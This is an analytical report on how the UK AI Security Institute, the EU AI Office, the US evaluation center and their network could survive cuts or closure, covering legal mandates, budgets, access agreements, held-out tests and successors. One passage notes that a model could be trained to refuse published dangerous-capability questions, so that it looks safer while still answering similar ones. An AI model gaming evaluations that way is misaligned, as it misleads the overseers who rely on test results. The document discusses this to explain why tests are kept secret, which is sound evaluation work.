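The AI Security Institute offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance", outside the standard pay framework for government technologists. The employer's pension contribution is about 29 percent of the base salary, excluding the allowance. The institute's advertisement for a director, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500. AI companies can pay several times as much, so the institute also depends on people who want to do this work in government.

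These arrangements are easier to undo than the budget. A future government could stop the allowance or insist on ordinary recruitment without closing the institute, and the best-qualified staff would probably leave first. The institute already has less of Jade Leung's time, because she stepped back for personal reasons in September 2026 from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she will continue to advise the government and work part-time at Stanford University.

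### The promised law

As of early December 2026, no act of Parliament establishes the institute or gives it powers over AI companies, although ministers had promised one before the institute was renamed in 2025. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government told a parliamentary committee it would put the institute "on a statutory footing" and would soon consult on a law for the companies developing the most powerful systems.

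The government then moved away from this promise. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether it planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Jones (2026) reported in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* that the government's legislative program of May 2026 contained no separate AI bill. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

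Members of Parliament have pressed for more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, praises the institute's work but notes that it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. A company can refuse to let it test a model before release, not report an incident, or release a model the institute thinks is unsafe. The committee lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the British system. The committee's remit covers the business department but not the Cabinet Office, so it does not oversee the institute's budget.

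Burnham responded to some of this on November 30. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a law to compel them.

A statute could establish the institute, require companies to give it access, or do both. If the institute were established by statute, a minister would have to go back to Parliament to abolish it, though the Treasury could still cut its funding, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. A legal duty on companies to give access would help protect the evaluation work, because the government would need an evaluator for them to deal with.

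### What a new government or spending review could do

Burnham's reorganization is the best evidence of how vulnerable the institute is. He abolished a department with a research budget of £58.5 billion over four years, and the public learned the details from a fact sheet. A prime minister could merge or close a unit of a few hundred people at least as easily. The next general election must take place by August 2029, at least seven months before the published budget plan ends, and the winner would not have to honor the plan.

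A spending review could come sooner, since Labour came into office planning to hold one every two years. The 2027 review could raise or cut the institute's budget for later years. A department looking for savings might also keep the budget the same and give the institute more tasks. Burnham has already asked it to write proposals for international standards and has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which leaves its staff less time to test models.

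The institute has political support for now. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credits Sunak with founding it and calls it a "global asset". It has survived two changes of prime minister, one of them a change of party. Greasley and Hanretty found no effect of party distance on closures in Britain, but James and colleagues found that ministers tended to close their predecessors' most publicized agencies. That could put the institute at risk, since few small units get as much attention.

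### The EU AI Office and its legal duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in early 2024 within its digital policy department. The office's main legal work comes from the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Part of the act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has it if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with three times that amount:

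1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. It must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any serious risks it finds.
3. It must keep technical documents up to date and report serious incidents to the AI Office.
4. If the documents do not settle whether the model could, say, help with a cyberattack, the Office can demand more information.
5. If that is still not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the company's software interface or to the source code.
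6. The Commission can then tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could demand information, evaluate models and impose fines only from August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

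This creates work that the British institute and the US center do not have. The Office receives a notification and a set of documents for every new model above the threshold, and a report for every serious incident. If the Office fell behind, companies and members of the European Parliament could point to files it had not read, whereas the British and US bodies do not have to account for tests they did not run.

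### Does a legal mandate make the Office durable?

The case for durability is that only a new EU law can remove these duties. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. The act also gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so it cannot leave enforcement to national regulators.

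The act protects the function much better than the organization. It defines "AI Office" to mean the Commission, so the Commission could split the Office, rename it or move its evaluators to another department and still meet its legal duty on paper. The act also states that the Office "may" evaluate a model, so the Office could meet the legal minimum by reading documents, without testing any models.

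Legislators can also change the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in some regulated products. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models alone and would have given the AI Office more systems to supervise. Companies had lobbied hard against the act, so the fact that the proposal spared these duties is some evidence that they are harder to weaken than the rest. The proposal also shows that a deadline set in law can be reopened before it arrives.

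The threshold is easier to weaken, because the Commission can amend it without reopening the whole act, unless Parliament or the member states object. Raising it tenfold, to 10²⁶, would free some developers from the strictest duties and leave the Office with fewer models to examine. Growth in training runs could be a good technical reason for the change, so it would be hard to tell whether the Commission was keeping the threshold current or reducing oversight.

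Funding is the weakest part of the AI Office's mandate. The Office reportedly started with €46.5 million moved from existing programs and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them promote AI, draft guidance or work on legal enforcement, so far fewer can test a model. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The EU's seven-year budget ends in 2027, and the Office will have to compete for money in the next one.

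The EU could have charged the companies for their supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms pay an annual fee toward the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee, and its fines do not go to the Office. The act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the Office has enough powers and resources, which will give the Office's supporters an occasion to ask for more.

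### The three bodies compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; a unit of the Cabinet Office | Commission decision of 2024; duties and powers in the AI Act | No statute of its own; NIST's general authority |
| Length of funding commitment | Published plan to March 2030, which ministers can change | EU budget framework to the end of 2027, with annual budgets inside it | One year at a time; stopgap funding until December 11, 2026 |
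| Budget | £60 million a year, plus £120 million over unstated years | Reportedly €46.5 million at the start | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them evaluators | "Tiny", in ABC News's words, with recent departures |
| Who can end the money | The prime minister, the Treasury or Cabinet Office ministers | The Commission, by moving staff; Parliament and member states, through the budget | Congress, or NIST within its own account |

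The budgets are not strictly comparable, because the EU figure covers far more than testing. Even so, the AI Office has the strongest legal powers but a smaller technical team than the UK institute. The institute cannot compel companies to cooperate, but developers have done so up to now, perhaps partly because its specialists find weaknesses that their own staff miss. If the institute lost those specialists, it could lose its access too. If the AI Office lost its specialists, it could still demand documents but would not have the staff to understand them.

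### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their new AI institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

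The network tries to make one country's test results usable in another. In its first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, and found that small differences in method could change a model's score. One institute might allow a longer answer, for example, or word the instructions differently. Later exercises, which Singapore and Japan helped lead, covered tests in several languages and tests of AI agents. If members agree on how to run a test, a small institute can rely on a larger one's results and spend its own money testing something else, such as how a model behaves in Swahili.

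In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the United States had dropped from its own institute's name six months earlier. It describes the narrower purpose of comparing measurement methods, which governments can support even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. That probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

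The network has no treaty and no independent source of income. Members pay for their own staff, travel and tests, and the coordinator pays most of the cost of organizing. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but that money did not pay for a permanent secretariat. This makes the network inexpensive to maintain but easy to neglect. A member can leave, or stop sending people to meetings, without breaking any law.

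If the United States left, the other members would lose their formal tie to the government with the most influence over the leading developers. They could continue the joint exercises, since several members have led them and many of the tests use open-weight models. Britain would also keep its access to unreleased American models, because its agreements are with the companies. But those agreements are voluntary, and the US government could discourage the companies from honoring them. Smaller members without such agreements would have to rely on what Britain was allowed to share.

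A British departure would do more immediate damage, because the network would lose its coordinator and its largest specialist team at once. Another member would have to take over coordination with a smaller staff and probably a smaller budget. Burnham's offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries could strengthen the network if the help is provided through the network. If Britain instead makes separate arrangements with each government, those countries may come to depend on one institute's budget and have less reason to learn to run the tests themselves.

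## What an AI evaluation body holds and what would outlast it

An AI evaluation body has software, test questions, agreements with developers, records of past tests, and the staff who ran those tests. If a government closed one, anyone could still use its published software. The agreements would be much harder to pass on because the companies would have to consent. Outsiders might never see most of the records.

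### Software that anyone can copy

The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing language models. Each test has a dataset of questions with correct answers or grading instructions. A component called a solver puts the questions to the model and can also tell it to reason step by step or criticize its own answer. A scorer then marks the result by comparing text or having another model grade it.

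The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation includes an example that tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. A tester can put the same questions to another company's model by changing a few words in a command. Inspect saves a log of every run, so others can check individual answers as well as the total score.

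The institute released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT license, according to the European Commission's Interoperable Europe website. This license lets anyone copy, change or sell the program if they keep the license notice, so people who already had a copy could keep using it if the institute closed. Within months, Inspect had more than 50 contributors, including other safety institutes and leading AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 286 forks, or separate copies, in about September 2025. Many people make a fork and never work on it, so the outside contributions are better evidence that somebody would maintain Inspect.

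Inspect needs a lot of maintenance. The listings for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) are dated May 20 and September 26, which is 47 version numbers in 129 days, or about one every three days. Companies keep changing how outside programs connect to their models, so an abandoned copy would gradually stop working with new models. It could still run old tests on models stored on the tester's own computer.

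Socket lists only two maintainers for the package. The main copy is in a GitHub account named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government abolished in 2023. The account has also outlasted DSIT, the institute's first host, but whoever controls it could still lock it. Users would then have to agree on which fork to follow, much as CVE's users would have had to agree on one list of software flaws. The institute could avoid most of this trouble if, before any closure, it gave an outside group the right to publish new versions.

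### Why publishing a secret test can ruin it

Inspect is only as useful as the questions people run on it. The most valuable questions are often in held-out tests, which evaluators keep secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web. If an evaluator posts a question and its answer, or somebody discusses them on a forum, a later model may learn the answer without learning how to solve the problem. Suppose a model can really solve a share *p* of a test's questions and has also memorized the answers to a random share *m*. Its expected score is

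*m* + (1 − *m*)*p*.

A model that can solve 50 percent of the questions and has memorized 30 percent of the answers scores 65 percent. A weaker model that can solve 40 percent of the questions and has memorized 50 percent of the answers scores 70 percent, so it looks better.

The effect varies between models, so evaluators cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well as on the public test.

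Tests also become too easy. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, when its GPT-4o model could solve about a third of them. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so some of the rise may have come from leaked answers. But the models had also improved, so even a secret version of the test would probably have become much less useful within two years.

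Publishing a test of dangerous abilities carries further risks. Questions about making a weapon could help someone make one. A developer could also train a model to refuse the published questions, so that the model looked safer but still answered similar ones.

An evaluator that is about to close should therefore give its secret questions to another evaluator instead of posting them online. The successor could run the tests and publish only the scores. This would not keep the questions secret forever, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can usually read what testers type. So the successor would also need people who can write new questions, just as CASP needs new protein structures for every round.

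### Agreements that depend on the company

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US center's first access agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers cannot get. The announcement gives no end date or notice period for the agreements and does not state whether another organization could take them over.

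NIST has published the full terms of a less sensitive arrangement for ARIA, a program in which people try chatbots on everyday tasks such as planning meals. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* lets either side withdraw with 30 days' notice. NIST may not pass on the company's connecting software and passwords except as the agreement allows, and it must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, apart from one copy it may keep to prove that it followed the rules. NIST can also publish anonymized conversations and scores, including those it collected before a company withdrew. A successor could therefore use the results but would need new permission to test the chatbot. The agreements for unreleased models are probably stricter.

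The British government's published agreements are shorter and looser. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the institute is to have "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. It is not legally binding and lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is also voluntary, has no end date and mentions only a possible new program for sharing technical information. Neither memorandum has a clause on transferring access to another body. More detailed agreements may exist, and *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

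DSIT signed the memorandum with Google DeepMind on behalf of the Crown, the legal name for the British state. Seven months later, the prime minister broke up the department. Another department can take over such an arrangement fairly easily because it also acts for the Crown. A university or charity would have to ask Google DeepMind for a new one.

Signing agreements with the host instead of the small unit inside it also helps them survive. Members of the US center's consortium have research agreements with NIST, so NIST could keep the consortium if it closed the center. When NIST changed the consortium's focus in 2026, existing members did not have to reapply, although NIST warned that it might ask them to sign amendments.

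Other governments' agreements are no more binding. The memorandum between Anthropic and the Australian Government (2026) is a statement of intent without legal effect. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an agreement with Anthropic to exchange information on evaluation methods, which is much less than a promise of access to unreleased models. Companies can stop cooperating under such agreements, but they could also sign similar ones with a successor body within days if they trusted it.

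AI companies have some reason to give a successor body access to their systems. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American evaluators deep access, and that the work helped the companies strengthen their safeguards. A company would get the same benefit from a successor with equally skilled staff, but it might refuse access to one that planned to publish embarrassing results.

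The US government could also continue some testing without the center. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would let officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before the developer shares them with other trusted partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the NSA, CISA and the Defense Department, but not NIST, among the agencies responsible for a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Other agencies could therefore plausibly take over the center's cyber testing, though the order provides no new money and the public would learn very little from a classified test.

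### Results that outsiders cannot see or repeat

By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The center has since stopped publishing its findings on particular models. If it closed, officials could send its files to another agency or an archive, but the confidentiality terms and security classifications could still apply, leaving the findings available to the government but not to the public.

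Outsiders need old results to measure progress. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on the center's test in 2025, and another scores 55 percent on a successor's test in 2027. The second test may simply be easier. The successor could check by running both models on the same test, but the company may have withdrawn the older model by then. The successor could instead run the newer model on the old test, but only if it had the questions and knew how many attempts the center gave each model, how long each model could work and which tools it could use.

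Researchers can reuse TREC's search collections for decades because the documents stay the same. An AI evaluator can get some of this stability by always testing a few open-weight models, because it can keep copies of them. If a successor reran the old test on one of these models and got a very different score, it would know that its method had changed. If the evaluator also saved its logs, a successor that thought the original grading was too generous could regrade the old answers without the old model.

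### Where the staff would go

There is little public evidence about staff turnover. ABC News reported departures from the US center but did not say how many. Chris Fall announced the May 2026 agreements as the center's director and had resigned by July 21, according to Stanciuc. The agreements were with NIST's center, so his resignation did not end them, but the companies lost the person they had just been dealing with.

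The evidence on where evaluators go comes mostly from a few leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, one of the companies the center tests. Jade Leung moved from her full-time jobs in the British government to part-time work at Stanford. These cases cannot show where most technical staff would go, but many would probably join the companies, which pay much more than either government.

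They would then still be using their skills, but for the companies they used to test. A former official could help a company find weaknesses in its own model, but could not freely tell the public about them. Confidentiality rules would also stop staff from taking much of what they knew to a nonprofit.

Climate Central continued NOAA's disaster database after hiring one scientist. An AI evaluation body is harder to rebuild by hiring one person because a test of biological risks may need a biologist to write the questions, an engineer to run the model and someone with a security clearance to interpret the answers. A successor would do best to hire a whole team before its members took separate jobs.

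### Who could take over

METR, the nonprofit that already shares tests with the US center, does the most similar work. It specializes in measuring the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It has tested some models before release, but on the companies' terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report, so private ownership would not solve the problem of secret results.

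Epoch AI, a research group funded largely by philanthropy, tracks AI progress and tests many models already on sale. Its difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, shows how a funder can weaken a held-out test. OpenAI paid for the original problems and received most of them with their solutions, while Epoch AI held some back. That access does not mean OpenAI trained on the problems, but it gave rival companies good reason to want results from the part OpenAI had not seen.

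MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, runs tests that many companies accept as common measures. AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots, has about 24,000 prompts, half of them secret. MLCommons members pay dues, so the consortium does not depend on a government budget. But several members build the systems it tests, and they might be slow to approve a test on which all their products would do badly.

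Universities could maintain public methods and train new evaluators. They are less suited to running the same test every month for years, because students graduate and grants favor new ideas. Many universities also want their researchers to be free to publish, which conflicts with the secrecy companies demand for unreleased models.

None of these organizations could take over the center's classified work without government permission, cleared staff and secure computers. They also couldn't call on the NSA's specialists or represent the United States in the international network. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, could more realistically take over tests of nuclear risk. It signed a memorandum on AI testing with the Commerce Department in 2024 (Department of Energy, 2024). The memorandum drew on President Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked, so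 the two departments might need a new memorandum.

A new organization could also coordinate private testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and choose one for each audit. AI companies that opted in would fund it through fees. Companies now choose any outside assessors themselves, and having the clearinghouse assign them would stop companies from picking lenient ones. But joining would be voluntary, so an AI company that disliked its auditor could leave, whereas a drug company has to pay the FDA's fees to get a drug reviewed. The clearinghouse would also be a small federal body whose funding could end.

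### An example: closing with 60 days' notice

A hypothetical center with 20 technical staff learns that it will close in 60 days. It has an open-source testing program, 300 secret questions, five access agreements and 12 unpublished reports, some on open-weight models and others on unreleased ones.

Sixty days contain about 43 working days, which gives the staff 860 person-days. If half of them leave for new jobs at the midpoint, 645 remain. Finishing the reports might take ten person-days each, or 120 in total, so the center has enough labor. Its main difficulty is getting permission from companies, reviewers and other agencies, who may have no reason to hurry. The director should write to all of them on the first day and leave simple jobs, such as uploading the software, until later.

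| What the center has | What can happen in 60 days | What it must have arranged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Software and written methods | Publish | An open license and an outside maintainer who can release new versions |
| Reports on open-weight models | Publish | A quick review process and drafts that are nearly complete |
| Secret questions | Deposit with another evaluator, under restricted access | Secure storage there, and consent from any outside authors |
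| Reports and logs on unreleased models | Deposit in a restricted archive; publish a summary if the company agrees | A clause that allows summaries, or sets a date when secrecy ends |
| Classified results | Transfer to an agency with cleared staff | A named agency that has agreed to take them |
| Access agreements | Transfer if each company consents | A clause naming an acceptable successor |
| Companies' passwords and private software | Delete, apart from any copy the rules require | Nothing |
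| Unwritten knowledge | Mostly lost, unless a successor hires the team | Written notes on doubtful results, and an employer with money to hire |

The center should avoid ending its access agreements too early. If they had the same 30-day notice period as ARIA's, a notice sent on the first day of the closure would end testing halfway through. It would be better to keep testing until the last week, unless the companies objected.

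During that time, the staff should run the secret tests once more on two or three open-weight models and give the successor the questions, settings and full logs. The successor could then repeat the tests while the original staff were still there to explain any differences. If a model scored 62 percent for the center and 48 percent for the successor, the two teams could check whether one had given it more time or marked its answers more generously. After the sixtieth day, the successor would have to work this out from the files.
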